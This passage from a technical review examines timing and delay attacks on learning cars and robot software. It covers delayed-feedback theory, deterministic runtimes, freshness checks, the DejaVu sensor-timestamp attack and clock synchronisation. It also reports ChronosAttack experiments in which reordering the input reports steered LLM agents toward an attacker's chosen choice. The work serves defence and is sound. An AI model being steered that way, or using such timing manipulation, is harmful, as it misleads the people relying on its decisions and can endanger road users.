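If an algorithm such as D4PG sums the rewards of five steps in each update, one missing reward makes up to five updates unusable, so skipping them discards more data than the missing reward itself. No published experiment appears to compare these responses on a learning agent under attack, and the recommendations here are based only on the examples.

### What the theory assumes about delays

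Theorists have studied late feedback for two decades and proved that learning can succeed despite it. They measure success by regret, the difference between what the best fixed policy would have earned and what the learner earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Whether these proofs apply to an attacker depends on who sets the delays and what the learner knows about each reward.

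In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) label each piece of feedback with the number of the step it belongs to, which is the attribution guarantee in mathematical form. If the rewards for each action come from a fixed distribution, all rewards for braking are equally good samples. Their algorithm queues late rewards by action and passes them to an ordinary learner when that learner selects the action. The delay then adds a limited amount to the regret, and that amount depends on how many rewards are outstanding at once.

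If an adversary chooses the rewards, they are no longer interchangeable. Joulani and colleagues then run several copies of the learner, each of which waits for its own last reward before acting again. A constant delay of eight steps requires nine copies, and each handles a ninth of the n steps. If the regret of one copy grows as the square root of its steps, the total is

> 9 √(n/9) = 3 √n

The delay triples the bound on regret, but the average loss still shrinks. This supports the claim that delay slows learning without making it wrong, provided rewards are matched to the correct steps. But the proof requires that delays not depend on the learner's actions in the adversarial case, or on the rewards when distributions are fixed. Selective withholding violates both conditions.

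Learning without attribution is also possible. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards arriving at each step and doesn't know which actions earned them. Delays are random, independent of the rewards, and have a known average. The learner repeats each action long enough that most of what arrives must come from that action, which keeps regret nearly as low as with attribution.

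Losing attribution raises regret more when an adversary spreads out the rewards. In *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021) let the adversary distribute each loss over the current step and up to d later ones, and the learner again sees only sums. With K actions and T steps, the best achievable regret grows as √((d + 1)KT), compared with √((d + K)T) when the learner knows which action each loss belongs to. For three steering actions and a delay of eight steps, losing attribution raises the regret by a factor of √(27/11), or about 1.6, leaving out constants and logarithms.

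Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' algorithm repeats each action for at least 2d + 1 steps. With d at 8, the car would have to hold one steering command for 17 steps, or 17 metres, to learn whether it was good. Unlike a recommendation system, a car in a lane cannot run such experiments, which is a strong practical reason to give it identifiers.

A car's actions also change its state, which is usually modelled with a Markov decision process, where each action earns a reward and leads to a new state. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, proved the first regret bounds for such processes with late feedback and adversarial costs. Delays can be of any length, and the learner knows which episode the feedback belongs to. For N episodes with a total delay of D, regret grows at most as (N + D)^(2/3) if the learner sees only the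 costs of its own actions. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* improves this to the sum of a √N term and a √D term, for a learner that sees its states and actions immediately and only its losses late. Its algorithm deliberately postpones feedback so that it can use later episodes to judge an earlier policy, and this does not make regret grow faster with N.

| Source | Who sets the delays | What the learner knows about a reward |
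|---|---|---|
| Joulani and colleagues | chance or the environment, without regard to rewards or, in adversarial problems, to actions | its step |
| Pike-Burke and colleagues | chance, without regard to rewards | only a sum over unknown steps |
| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | an adversary, in advance, up to d steps | only a sum over unknown steps |
| Lancewicki and colleagues, 2021 | chance, possibly depending on the reward | its action |
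| Lancewicki and colleagues, 2020 | an adversary, in advance, without limit | its episode |
| *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* | an adversary, in advance, without limit | its episode |

An adversary who fixes the delays in advance is much weaker than an attacker in the scheduler, who can see what the car does before choosing a delay. The first adversary can plan to hold back the reward for step 40, but they don't know whether the car will brake or coast then, so they cannot single out the good braking rewards. Permanent withholding also weakens the bounds directly. If the losses from one episode in a hundred never arrive, the total delay D grows with the square of the number of episodes, so √D grows in proportion to that number. The bound then no longer guarantees that the average loss will shrink towards zero.

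Only the 2021 bandit results allow the delay to depend on the reward. They cover an attacker who follows a fixed rule, such as holding back every +2 for an hour, but not one who reads the Q-network and changes the rule as the car learns.

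## Logical time and the fixed order of computation

With identifiers, every task must check that it is reading the right data, and if one check is missing, a delay can change the result. Engineers can instead leave the matching to the runtime, the program that starts the tasks and passes data between them. The runtime labels every event with a logical time and processes events in the order of their labels. This makes execution deterministic, meaning that the same labelled inputs always give the same outputs, whatever the speed of the computer. If an attacker slows down a task, it finishes later but computes the same result.

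### Where ordinary software loses the order

Much concurrent software follows the actor model, in which independent components send each other messages and process them as they arrive. *High-Performance Deterministic Concurrency using Lingua Franca* (Menard, Chorlian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank account with a balance of zero. One user deposits money, another tries to withdraw some, and the account rejects any withdrawal that would make the balance negative. The withdrawal succeeds only if the deposit arrives first, and the actor model doesn't define which outcome is correct. Anyone who can delay one of the two messages can therefore choose the outcome.

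The robotics framework ROS 2 has a similar weakness. Its programs consist of callbacks, which are functions that run when a timer expires or a message arrives. An executor decides which callback runs next. In *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling*, Teper, Bell and colleagues (2024) explain that the default executor collects at most one waiting job per task, then runs the whole batch without interruption before looking for new work. An urgent job that arrives just after the executor collects a batch has to wait until that batch finishes. If the batch takes longer than a timer's period, the executor may skip some of that timer's jobs. On the test track, one slow callback could make the car miss a step.

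Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, measured how much the order varies without an attacker. They ran a benchmark that imitates the structure of the self-driving software Autoware 20 times, for 60 seconds each. Its planning component has six inputs, which form 15 pairs. For 12 of these pairs, the share of cases in which one input came first varied by more than ten percentage points between runs. For three pairs, the usual order reversed completely. When the same callbacks ran under Lingua Franca, the order of every pair was identical in all 20 runs.

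### Reactors and their labels

Lingua Franca is a language for coordinating code written in ordinary languages such as C or Python. It implements the reactor model, in which a program consists of components called reactors. Each reactor has private state and a set of reactions, the functions that do the computing. Reactors exchange data only through ports and connections the programmer has declared, so the runtime has a complete map of the dependencies between reactions.

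Every event carries a label (t, m), where t is a time and m is a microstep, a counter that orders events with the same time. The order is

> (t, m) precedes (t′, m′) if t < t′, or if t = t′ and m < m′

If a reaction schedules an event with no delay, that event gets the next microstep, so it still comes after its cause.

A reaction can read only the values present at its own label. Reactions in the same reactor run one at a time, in the order the programmer declared them, while those in different reactors can run in parallel unless one needs the other's output. *PretVM* (2024) summarises the resulting guarantee that, at any label, no reaction runs before all the events it depends on are known. This guarantee doesn't involve the real clock, so slow execution can't break it.

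By default, the runtime waits until the real clock reaches the time on an event's label before processing the event, but it can fall behind. A programmer can therefore give a reaction a deadline, which in Lingua Franca limits how long after its labelled time the reaction may start. If the reaction would start too late, the runtime instead runs a separate piece of code called the deadline handler. Lee, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems*, point out that programs are deterministic except when such fault handlers run. Whether a handler runs depends on when the reaction would start in real time, which an attacker can influence.

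### One step of the lane-keeping learner

Suppose the car's five tasks are five reactors in one program, and a timer triggers sensing every 100 milliseconds. Step 40 of a run then begins at 4,000 milliseconds.

1. At label (4000, 0), sensing captures an image and the car's position. Inference picks a steering command and sends it to the motor and the learner, which opens a transition with this state and action.
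2. At (4100, 0), sensing captures the next measurement. The reward reactor scores the car's position in it and sends the score to the learner.
3. Two of the learner's reactions run at this label. The first completes the open transition with the score and the new measurement, and the second opens the transition for step 41. Because the programmer declared them in this order, the second can't overwrite data that the first still needs.
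4. If the car has left the track, the first reaction also schedules an end-of-run event with no delay, which gets the label (4100, 1). By the time the runtime processes it, the penalty is already in the last transition of the run. The learner then discards the transition it has just opened for step 41.

If an attacker slows the reward computation by 300 milliseconds, the score still describes the measurement labelled 4100, because the reaction can't read a later one. This prevents the fault in which a late reward task scores the newest measurement. The estimates are the same as without the attack, provided the learner draws its random numbers from a fixed seed and the sensors deliver the same data.

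However, the sensors won't deliver the same data. In a single program, the runtime moves to the next label only after all reactions at the current one have finished. Sensing for label 4200 therefore runs at about 4,400 milliseconds on the real clock and captures the road as it looks then. The learner records an ordinary step of 100 milliseconds, although the car has moved three metres instead of one. The delay no longer mixes up the rewards, but it now makes the steering late and distorts the measurements. A deadline of 20 milliseconds on the sensing reaction would catch the delay, and its handler could slow the car and mark the step as unusable.

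All of this assumes that the attacker can slow down a task but can't change the runtime. An attacker who replaces the runtime can ignore the labels.

### Outputs at fixed instants

Logical execution time is a second way to make a program deterministic. A task reads its inputs when it starts and releases its outputs a fixed time later, even if it finishes early. *Timetide* (2025) describes such a task by its period, its offset and the time between its start and its output. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (2019), a study of automotive software, explains that such a task always takes up some logical time, whereas a reaction in a reactor takes none, and that reactors enforce real-time limits only where the programmer sets a deadline.

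*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ROS 2. In its example, a detector looks for objects in camera images and a planner computes a command every 20 milliseconds. Under ordinary ROS 2, a change in the detector's running time made the planner use the second image instead of the third for its command at 40 milliseconds. In the paper's scheme, the detector's output always appears 25 milliseconds after the detector reads an image and reaches the planner 4 milliseconds later. In every run, the command at 60 milliseconds therefore uses the image that the camera task started capturing at 20 milliseconds.

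Huang and colleagues prove that a program's behaviour under this scheme doesn't depend on the scheduler or the computer. Their proof considers the computations in order of start time. Each computation's inputs come from earlier computations whose outputs are already fixed, so its own outputs are fixed too. A detector that finds nothing still sends an empty record, because otherwise the content of an image would determine which later computations run.

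The scheme is used for simulation, where the clock can wait for a slow computation. In a moving car the clock can't wait, so each task has to finish before its output is due. If the detector normally takes 10 milliseconds and its output is due after 25, an attacker can delay it by up to 15 milliseconds without changing the car's behavior. A longer delay breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. The drawback of this margin is that the car always waits until the output is due, so it uses older data than it would if it used each result as soon as it was ready.

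Teper and colleagues measured this slowdown in a small test program by adding logical delays to its connections. Increasing the total delay from 0 to 25 milliseconds raised the median end-to-end time from about 10 to 27 milliseconds. The standard deviation fell from 2.4 milliseconds to less than 0.1 once the delay reached 20 milliseconds.

In the Autoware benchmark, the average time from laser scan to control signal was about 101 milliseconds in every run under Lingua Franca. Under default ROS 2, it ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds after start-up, depending on how two timers lined up when the program started. A car moving at ten metres a second travels about 85 centimetres in the time between those two extremes, so it could respond differently to a policy from one run to the next, even if the policy was trained on the same car.

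A logical delay can also keep slow computation from holding up the steering. *Maxwait* (Paladino, Li and Lee, 2026) describes a control loop that runs 100 times a second while a separate program estimates the system's state in the background. Each estimate gets a time label 100 milliseconds later than those of its inputs, which leaves time to compute it. The car's learner could also run in the background and send an updated policy to the steering program at a fixed logical time.

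### The speed of a deterministic learner

In *Efficient Parallel Reinforcement Learning Framework using the Reactor Model*, Kwok, Lohstroh and Lee (2023) compared Lingua Franca with Ray, a widely used framework that runs reinforcement learning on actors. Training was faster with Lingua Franca, even though it enforces an order of computation. Their design uses one kind of reactor to collect experience, another to store it for replay, and a third to update the policy. They ran each test on a single computer.

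| Test | Setting | Lingua Franca compared with Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation in OpenAI Gym | 16 parallel workers | 1.21 times the throughput |
| Simulation of Atari games | 16 parallel workers | 11.62 times the throughput |
| Synchronised parallel Q-learning | blackjack, batches of 500 samples | 31.2 percent less training time |
| Multi-agent inference | ten agents at a simulated road junction | 5.12 times as fast |

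This is partly because the connections between reactors are fixed, so the runtime needs fewer locks and coordination messages. But Kwok and colleagues also used a modified version of Python in which several threads can run at once and share memory. Ray has to convert data before moving it between processes, which is slow for game images. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of determinism, but it shows that a learner can run in a fixed order without becoming slower. Results from Menard and colleagues agree with this. On general benchmarks, their Lingua Franca programs ran 1.86 and 1.42 times as fast as two popular actor frameworks.

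These experiments measured speed and did not test resistance to attack. All of them ran in simulators, and nobody delayed a reward or took processor time away from the learner. The case for determinism as a defence rests on the proofs and on the measurements of order in ROS 2, which involved no learning.

### Labels that come too late

Determinism holds for a given set of labelled inputs, so the source of the labels matters. Lingua Franca brings in outside events through a "physical action", which takes the label from the local clock when the event enters the program. *Ensuring Deterministic Timing in a Federated GNSS Correction Pipeline with Lingua Franca* (2026), a study of satellite positioning, describes this as the boundary between unpredictable hardware time and deterministic execution. Menard and colleagues count these labels as part of the input. If a delay before the boundary changes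 the label, the program receives a different input and produces the wrong result, even though it executes correctly.

Suppose a separate device scores the car's driving, and each score gets its label when it reaches the program. If an attacker delays every score by 100 milliseconds, each one gets the label of the next step. The learner then completes every transition with the previous step's reward, the same shift that reversed the estimates in the braking example. Replaying the same labelled inputs reproduces the wrong estimates exactly, which could help an engineer find the fault afterwards but doesn't protect the car during the attack.

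The same problem can arise inside a program. A logical connection between two reactors preserves the sender's label. *Xronos* (2022) explains that a physical connection replaces that label with a reading of the clock. The two differ by one character in the source code, where a logical connection is written `->` and a physical one `~>`. A review of a learner for delay attacks should therefore check for physical connections on the path of its rewards.

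The remedy is to attach the label as close to the sensor as possible and preserve it, although the label is only as reliable as the sensor's clock. Many sensors don't support this. Paladino and colleagues acknowledge that Lingua Franca typically can't control the clocks of sensor devices, and suggest resampling the data at times set by a clock it can control. Resampling aligns the labels of different sensors, but it gives even old readings new labels.

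### How long to wait for another computer

When a program runs on several computers, each of them has to decide when it is safe to process an event, because a message with an earlier label may still be on its way. Paladino and colleagues allow a component to move on to label t when one of two conditions holds:

> every input is known up to t, or T ≥ t + w

Here T is the reading of the component's own clock and w is the longest time the component will wait. Messages on each connection arrive in order, so an input is known up to t once a message labelled t or later has arrived. If w is infinite, the component never processes events out of order, but one missing message can stop it forever. If w is finite, a message can arrive after the component has moved past that message's label. The runtime then calls a fault handler, which still has access to the original label.

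If an attacker delays a labelled message by less than w, the component responds later but produces the same results. If the delay exceeds w, the message triggers the fault handler when it arrives. A message that never arrives does not trigger the handler, so Paladino and colleagues add a timer that checks whether each expected input is present.

In their example of automatic emergency braking, a laser scanner reports every 50 milliseconds and a radar every 100, and the controller waits up to 50 milliseconds when it expects messages from both. The braking reaction has to start within 50 milliseconds of the labelled time. If an attacker holds back the radar message, the wait alone uses up that limit. With these numbers, the deadline handler would run instead of the normal braking code, so the handler has to be able to brake.

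Lee and colleagues express the underlying trade-off as a theorem about consistency, availability and latency, which they first published in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021). Unavailability, A, is the longest time between the label of an outside input and the moment the component processes it. Latency, L, is the time from a message's label at the sender to its arrival by the receiver's clock, and it includes computing time, network delay and clock error. Inconsistency, C, is how far the receiver's information may lag behind in logical time. For one sender that doesn't itself have to wait, and a receiver that waits only as long as this requires,

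> A = max(0, L − C)

Suppose the test car's lane detector runs on a second computer with a latency of 30 milliseconds, and the safety driver presses the brake pedal. If the braking program tolerates no inconsistency, it has to wait 30 milliseconds for the lane data before it can process the pedal. If it accepts lane data that lags by 50 milliseconds, it can respond at once. But if an attacker adds 200 milliseconds to the latency, the program has to wait 180 milliseconds even with that tolerance, and the car travels 1.8 metres in that time. To keep the response fast, the program has to act without the lane data.

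Lee and colleagues argue that whether a system should wait for consistency or proceed without it depends on the application. A brake pedal should work immediately, whatever the state of the vision system. Self-driving cars at a junction should stop if they can't agree on who goes first. Lingua Franca supports both approaches. Its central coordinator waits to preserve consistency, while its decentralised one proceeds after a set time. The decentralised version would be dangerous at the junction. If the network failed completely, no message would arrive out of order, so no fault handler would run and each car would act on its own information.

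In a car that learns as it drives, the steering program should wait only briefly, because an old command may be better than none, while the learning program can wait indefinitely for a missing reward, as in the earlier option of halting learning. This only works if the two programs run separately and the steering program doesn't wait for the learning program.

### When the fixed order is a bad one

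Determinism guarantees that the order is always the same, but the programmer still has to choose it. Paladino and colleagues describe an aircraft door that has to disarm its escape slide before it opens. When the disarm and open commands carry the same label, the program handles them in the order in which the programmer declared the reactions. If the declarations were reversed, the door would open before the slide was disarmed, and the slide would deploy every time.

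The tree-planting task from ChronosAttack shows how much can depend on this choice. Moving one report from first to last changed Qwen3's decision in every trial. When Moafi and Vashagh tried all 24 orders of the four reports, three of the four models chose the programme the attacker wanted in every trial under some orders and in none under others. The fourth, GPT-5.6 Terra, never chose it under the attacker's original order, but did so in 60 percent of trials under an order found by searching.

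Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the attacker's target in 60 percent of trials when the defence waited for all the reports and presented them in a fixed order, compared with 37 percent when the model read them in their natural order without an attack. The fixed order was the same as the natural order, so the increase came either from showing all the reports at once or from chance, which is possible because the difference is only seven trials out of 30.

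Summarising each report separately before the model compared them worked better. Under the original attack, Gemini chose the target in 0 of 30 trials instead of 27, and Qwen3 in 0 instead of 30. But Gemini had often chosen the target without any attack, so this defence also changed its ordinary decisions.

These agents were not learning, but a Q-learner can also be sensitive to order. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, a reward of +1 followed by −1 leaves the estimate at −0.25, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.25. Both orders credit the rewards to the right action. A plain average would be 0 in either order, but a learner that averages over its whole history adapts more slowly when conditions change.

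## Freshness and consistency of sensor data

Even a deterministic program can receive sensor data that describes a stretch of road the car has already left. The data may also come from different moments, so that the program combines an image of one place with a position fix for another.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Data-flow Availability*, studied timing faults in robot software and found that most came from a mismatch in time between the data and the physical world. They describe the mismatch with three properties. Two of them are freshness and consistency, as defined earlier. The third is stability, which is how little freshness varies from one step to the next. If t is the time at which a sensor captured a measurement, a program can test all three against limits set by the engineer:

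> freshness: current time − t < limit
>
> consistency: latest t − earliest t < limit
>
> stability: longest interval between captures − shortest interval < limit

Suppose the car on the test track needs data less than 100 milliseconds old, with capture times no more than 30 milliseconds apart. If its camera image is 10 milliseconds old and its position fix is 90 milliseconds old, both are fresh but inconsistent. The car moved 80 centimetres between the two captures, so on a bend the reward task may miscalculate the distance from the centre of the lane. If both are 400 milliseconds old, they are consistent but stale, and the reward task calculates the correct reward for where the car was four metres earlier.

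Unstable data can pass both of those tests. Suppose the car uses a new measurement every 100 milliseconds, and the measurements are alternately 20 and 90 milliseconds old. The intervals between captures then alternate between 30 and 170 milliseconds. A program that assumes every interval is 100 milliseconds and divides the distance travelled by that time gets speeds of 3 and 17 metres a second, although the car is moving steadily at 10. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, it rises and falls with these errors.

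Li and Zhang's stability formula also contains the expected interval, but it cancels out when they compare one interval with another. An attacker who stretches every interval from 100 to 200 milliseconds therefore passes the stability test. To detect this, the engineer has to separately compare the intervals with the expected one.

This matters for a learner because the measurements in a transition should not all come from the same moment. The next state should come exactly one step after the state. Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, developed a measure for such cases. In their example, a program combines two camera images taken 100 milliseconds apart with one laser scan from halfway between them. Older definitions, which measure every capture time against a single reference time, give a misalignment of 50 milliseconds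 even when everything works perfectly. Kuhse and colleagues instead let the designer specify the intended offsets. For the car's transitions, that would give

> misalignment = t(next state) − t(state) − 100 ms

In the earlier example, a slow reward computation stretched a step to 300 milliseconds, but the learner recorded it as an ordinary step. This measure would have shown a misalignment of 200 milliseconds. However, it stays at zero if all measurements are equally late, so the learner also needs a freshness test.

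### Timing bugs in seven robotics projects

Li and Zhang searched the public records of seven open-source projects, including Autoware, Baidu's self-driving software Apollo and Google's mapping software Cartographer, and collected 189 timing bugs. In 103 of them, the developers had left out a timing limit or specified it inadequately. Many of the others were ordinary programming errors in schedulers and timers. Developers mostly guard against mistimed data with hand-written timestamp comparisons, which appear in more than 340 places in Autoware.

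One bug in Cartographer took several attempts to fix. The software estimated a robot's speed by dividing the change in position between two laser scans by the time between them. If a scan arrived out of order, that time was negative, so the developers added a check on the order. But two scans in the right order could still be so close together in time that a small error in position produced an enormous speed estimate. The developers then discarded scans that followed the previous one too closely.

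Li and Zhang built a system called Kairos to replace such hand-written checks. It works as follows.

1. The developer adds a line to the program where it uses the data, for example to require that the image and the position fix have capture times within 30 milliseconds of each other. Kairos can also look for a suitable limit by disturbing the robot's timing and observing when it drives badly.
2. The compiler traces how data travel from the sensors to that line and inserts code that carries the capture times along. Where several streams merge, the result can keep the whole range of their capture times.
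3. Each time the program reaches the line, it tests the limit.
4. If the data fail, Kairos discards the current run of the task, raises the task's priority, or lets it finish and skips its next run. The developer chooses which.
5. Kairos passes this decision to the schedulers in the robotics framework, the operating system and the network software. Otherwise the framework might treat a task as urgent while the operating system runs something else.

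After inspecting the 189 bugs, three experienced developers judged that Kairos could address 111, 76 with its built-in responses and 35 with custom ones. Li and Zhang reproduced only two of the bugs. In the Cartographer case, bad timing put the robot up to 10.3 metres off course. Kairos reduced this to 0.19 metres, about as good as the official fix.

In tests on Autoware, the small Jackal ground vehicle and the Turtlebot3 indoor robot, Kairos added an average of 2.8 percent to the time from sensor reading to motor command. With the processors under heavy artificial load, collisions in 100 runs fell from 45 to 16 on Autoware, from 12 to 4 on the Jackal and from 35 to 13 on the Turtlebot3. The robots were safer largely because the software discarded bad results, which also made the robots slower. In one Jackal run, it dropped nearly a third of the frames and the mission took 56.8 percent longer.

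The load came from a standard stress-testing tool, not an attacker, and the robots ran conventional navigation software. In a learning agent, discarding a stale measurement would also leave a reward missing if that measurement was needed to compute it. An attacker could therefore delay only the measurements behind good rewards so that the freshness test discards them, which is the selective withholding described earlier.

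Kairos also reads the capture times from the sensors' own messages, so its tests are only as accurate as those timestamps.

### How software pairs an image with a scan

Many self-driving systems combine colour and texture from camera images with distances that LiDAR sensors measure using laser pulses. This is known as sensor fusion. The two sensors usually run at different rates, so an image rarely has a LiDAR scan from exactly the same instant.

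A standard component of ROS 2 solves this by keeping a short queue of recent messages from each sensor. For each image, it finds the scan with the nearest timestamp and accepts the pair if

> |t_C − t_L| ≤ τ

Here t_C and t_L are the timestamps of the camera image and the LiDAR scan, and τ is a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1 seconds, the car may have moved a metre between the image and the scan, even if both timestamps are correct. The component does not check the contents of the image or the scan.

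*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat et al., 2025; accepted at SaTML 2026) presents DejaVu, an attack that exploits the difference between the reported timestamp t and the true capture time u. Good fusion requires |u_C − u_L| to be small, but the software can only calculate |t_C − t_L|.

Suppose the LiDAR captures a scan at 3,600 milliseconds, but an attacker changes its timestamp to 4,000. The software pairs it with an image captured at 4,010 milliseconds. The reported difference is 10 milliseconds, well within the tolerance, while the true difference is 410. If the attacker also relabels an equally old image, the pair is consistent, but both the scan and the image are about 400 milliseconds older than their timestamps indicate.

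According to Shahriar and colleagues, fusion software relies on three assumptions:

- The sensors' clocks are synchronised, and nobody has tampered with the synchronisation.
- The computers attached to the sensors write correct timestamps.
- The robotics framework delivers authentic and fresh messages from the genuine sender.

DejaVu breaks one or more of these. It leaves images and scans intact, but some versions change the timestamp or resend an old message, which goes beyond a delay attack in the strict sense. The effect on the fusion software is the same as that of a delay that no timestamp reveals.

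### Detection, tracking and the effect of one late frame

Shahriar and colleagues tested three existing models on two public collections of driving data, KITTI from Karlsruhe and nuScenes from Boston and Singapore. They delayed only the test data and did not retrain the models. MVXNet and BEVFusion detect objects in three dimensions, and MMF-JDT also tracks them from frame to frame. The table gives standard detection and tracking accuracy scores for cars.

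| Model and data | Delayed sensor | Delay | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, KITTI | LiDAR | one frame | 88.5% |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | camera | one frame | 7.4% |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | LiDAR | one frame | 65.6% |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | both | one frame | 89.2% |
| MMF-JDT, KITTI | camera | three frames | 73% |
| MMF-JDT, KITTI | both | five frames, constant | 1.4% |
| MMF-JDT, KITTI | both | up to five frames, random | 60.5% |

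Delaying the LiDAR data by one KITTI frame, about a tenth of a second, cut MVXNet's car detection score from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100, whereas delaying the camera data had almost no effect.

The rows in which both sensors are late show the effects of freshness and consistency separately. BEVFusion lost most of its score even though its paired inputs matched each other, because the cars had moved since the data was recorded. The tracker tolerated a constant delay on both sensors but not random delays, which Shahriar and colleagues attribute to the broken sequence. Tracking depends less on exact positions than detection does, so a tracker can score well on half-second-old data that would be dangerous to use for steering.

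In an independent study, *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025) used plain delays and assumed that the data remained authentic. They compared four detectors that combine sensor data at different stages. The table shows the share of vehicles each detector found in an urban traffic scene.

| Detector | What it combines | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | LiDAR 200 ms late |
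|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L | raw data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| EPNet | extracted features | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| CLOCs | each sensor's proposed objects | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Frustum ConvNet | LiDAR data filtered by camera detections | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that combining raw data early makes a detector more robust, because the detector can use one sensor to compensate for the other. The evidence is thin, since they tested only one detector for each design. MVXNet, which also combines data early according to Shahriar and colleagues, collapsed after a delay half as long.

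Accuracy scores can also hide the damage from delays. In some scenes, detection improved again as the delay grew, because another vehicle had reached the first one's earlier position. The camera and the LiDAR showed different vehicles in the same place, which counted as a successful detection.

### On a test bench and in a driving simulator

To test DejaVu on hardware, Shahriar and colleagues connected four Raspberry Pi computers through an automotive network. Two replayed recorded camera and LiDAR data, and a third combined them. The fourth, controlled by the attacker, took over the network's reference clock and repeatedly set it back by 0.2 seconds, without sending any sensor data. The fusion software kept accepting pairs whose timestamps were within its tolerance of 0.1 seconds, even as their true capture times came to differ by much more than that.

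In another test on this equipment, the attacker shifted the LiDAR timestamps by five seconds but left the scans up to date. The software then paired the scans with the wrong images. Fresh data can therefore become inconsistent even when no message arrives late.

Shahriar and colleagues also attacked Autoware in a simulated district of Tokyo. The attacker posed as the car's LiDAR sensors and sent old scans with new timestamps. In one scenario, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. These scenarios show that such failures can happen, but the paper gives no collision rate. Nobody has tried the attack on a physical vehicle. The attacker would first need access to the vehicle's internal network and then have to cope with its natural variations in timing.

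### Defences that look beyond the timestamp

Timestamps are still useful. Finkenzeller and colleagues point out that a timestamp written before a message enters the network exposes a simple delay, so the attacker also has to manipulate the clock. Shahriar and colleagues recommend signed timestamps from hardware clocks, sequence numbers and several independent time sources. A signature would stop the impostor in the Autoware test from putting new timestamps on old scans, unless the impostor has the sensor's key. It would not help if the attacker controls the sensor's computer, which can sign a false timestamp, or if an uncompromised sensor signs a timestamp from a clock that is wrong.

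A detector can instead compare what the sensors captured. Shahriar and colleagues trained a model to convert images and scans into a common numerical form, in which data from the same moment look similar. A second program learned the normal pattern of similarity over three consecutive messages and flagged departures from it. The probability that it rated an attacked sample as more suspicious than a normal one was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes for constant attacks, and 0.92 and 0.88 for random ones. Guessing would give 0.5.

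Even a good detector of this kind could raise false alarms often enough to be a nuisance. If it checks ten pairs a second, a false-alarm rate of one percent would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

Detection also depends on the sensors disagreeing. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) describes AION, a more elaborate detector from the same group. AION scored between 0.92 and 0.98 when the attacker disturbed one sensor. When the attacker froze both streams, its score fell to 0.13 on KITTI and 0.10 on nuScenes, far worse than guessing. The frozen images and scans matched so well that AION rated them less suspicious than normal driving. A car waiting at a red light can also produce matching images and scans that don't change.

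Both papers suggest comparing the streams with the car's measured motion, which could close this gap. If the wheel sensors show that the car has moved four metres while the camera and LiDAR show no movement, something is wrong. To avoid detection, the attacker would then have to delay the wheel sensor data as well.

Another approach is to make the perception model tolerate mistimed data. *AsyncBEV* (2026) reports that further training on such data made two detectors more robust when the camera and LiDAR were not synchronized, though the benefit differed between the detectors. This addresses inconsistency but does not ensure that the data are fresh.

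### When the state and the reward are wrong together

A timestamp test checks the time recorded on a measurement, not its actual age, so an old measurement with a wrong timestamp can pass. For a learner, this is worse than a late reward alone, because the state and the reward often come from the same sensors and can both be out of date.

Suppose an attacker delays all of the test car's camera and position data by one step and gives it timestamps that look current. The measurement labelled 12-40 then shows where the car was at the start of step 39, and the measurement labelled 12-41 shows where it was at the start of step 40. The learner uses them as the state and next state for step 40, and computes the reward from the later one. The state, next state and reward are consistent with each other, and every identifier matches, but the transition pairs the action from step 40 with movement caused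 by the action at step 39. In the braking example, this would again reverse the values of braking and coasting.

Missed objects could also mislead the learner through the reward. Suppose the reward penalises driving too close to other vehicles, and the system uses one detector to compute both the state and the penalty. If a late scan makes the detector miss an oncoming truck, the truck does not appear in the state, the learner receives no penalty for driving towards it, and the step is recorded as safe.

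These effects on learning are an inference, because Shahriar and colleagues attacked perception models and a conventional driving system and did not train an agent on the mistimed data.

If the inference is right, part of the reward should come from a source that doesn't share the perception system's sensors or clock. In Kendall and colleagues' car, this source was the safety driver, who ended the episode by taking over. An attacker could delay the takeover signal too, but only by attacking a second path.

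## Trusted clocks and delayed synchronisation messages

Each sensor computer timestamps its data with its own clock, and no two clocks run at exactly the same rate. If one clock gains 10 microseconds a second on another, which is normal for quartz, they are 36 milliseconds apart after an hour. That drift alone would exceed the test car's 30-millisecond limit on consistency. The waiting rules for reactors on several computers also depend on the clocks agreeing. Devices therefore keep correcting their clocks against a shared reference. An attacker who interferes with these corrections can make timestamps wrong without touching the sensor data, as DejaVu did on the test bench.

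### Four times and one assumption

The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) can bring clocks on a network to within a microsecond of each other. One exchange works as follows.

1. The reference computer sends a Sync message and records the sending time t₁.
2. The device records the arrival time t₂ on its own clock.
3. The device sends a Delay Request and records the sending time t₃.
4. The reference computer records the arrival time t₄. It also tells the device t₁ and t₄.

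Let θ be the offset, meaning how far the device's clock is ahead of the reference. If the Sync message travels for d₁ and the request for d₂, then

> t₂ − t₁ = d₁ + θ
>
> t₄ − t₃ = d₂ − θ

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives

> ((t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)) / 2 = θ + (d₁ − d₂) / 2

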